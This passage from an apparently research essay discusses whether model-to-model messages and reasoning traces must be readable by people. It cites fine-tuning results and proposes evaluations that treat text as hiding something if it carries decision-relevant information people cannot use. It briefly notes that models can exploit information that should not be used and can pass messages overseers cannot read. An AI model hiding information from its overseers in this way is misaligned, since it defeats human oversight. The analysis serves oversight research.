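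Someone might object that a message meant only for models doesn't have to make sense to people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) provide some support for this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on different kinds of reasoning about questions involving dates and events, including raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, and correct steps generated by an algorithm. The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

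A hundred people also rated the reasoning, 25 for each kind. They scored whether they could follow each step without confusion on a five-point scale, giving the raw traces 3.46, the summaries 4.54 and the algorithm's steps 4.84. Yet the algorithm's steps were among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose traces for their effect on models and write separate explanations for people. But the models learned from these traces in training, so a frozen receiver that only reads a trace might respond differently.

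The objection is right about usefulness, because true information can help a receiver in any form the receiver can read. But if people can't read the messages, they have to supervise mainly by outcomes, and the loan experiment shows that a good outcome score can come from information that should not have been used. Unreadable messages are therefore easier to accept for chess puzzles than for decisions about people.

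Anwar and colleagues suggest that evaluators who want people to be able to oversee a model's reasoning could use human readers as the fixed standard. A message would then count as hiding something if it contained information relevant to the decision that people couldn't use. Duan and colleagues' text would fail by that standard, even though models from several families can read it.

Developers can also provide a readable version alongside the original, as Kim and Lee do with their rewritten solutions. The evaluator should measure the receivers' uplift with each version. If the original gives 20 points and the readable version gives 18, the developers can use the readable one and lose little. If the readable version gives only 5, it leaves out most of what helped the receivers, so reading it isn't enough to understand the original.
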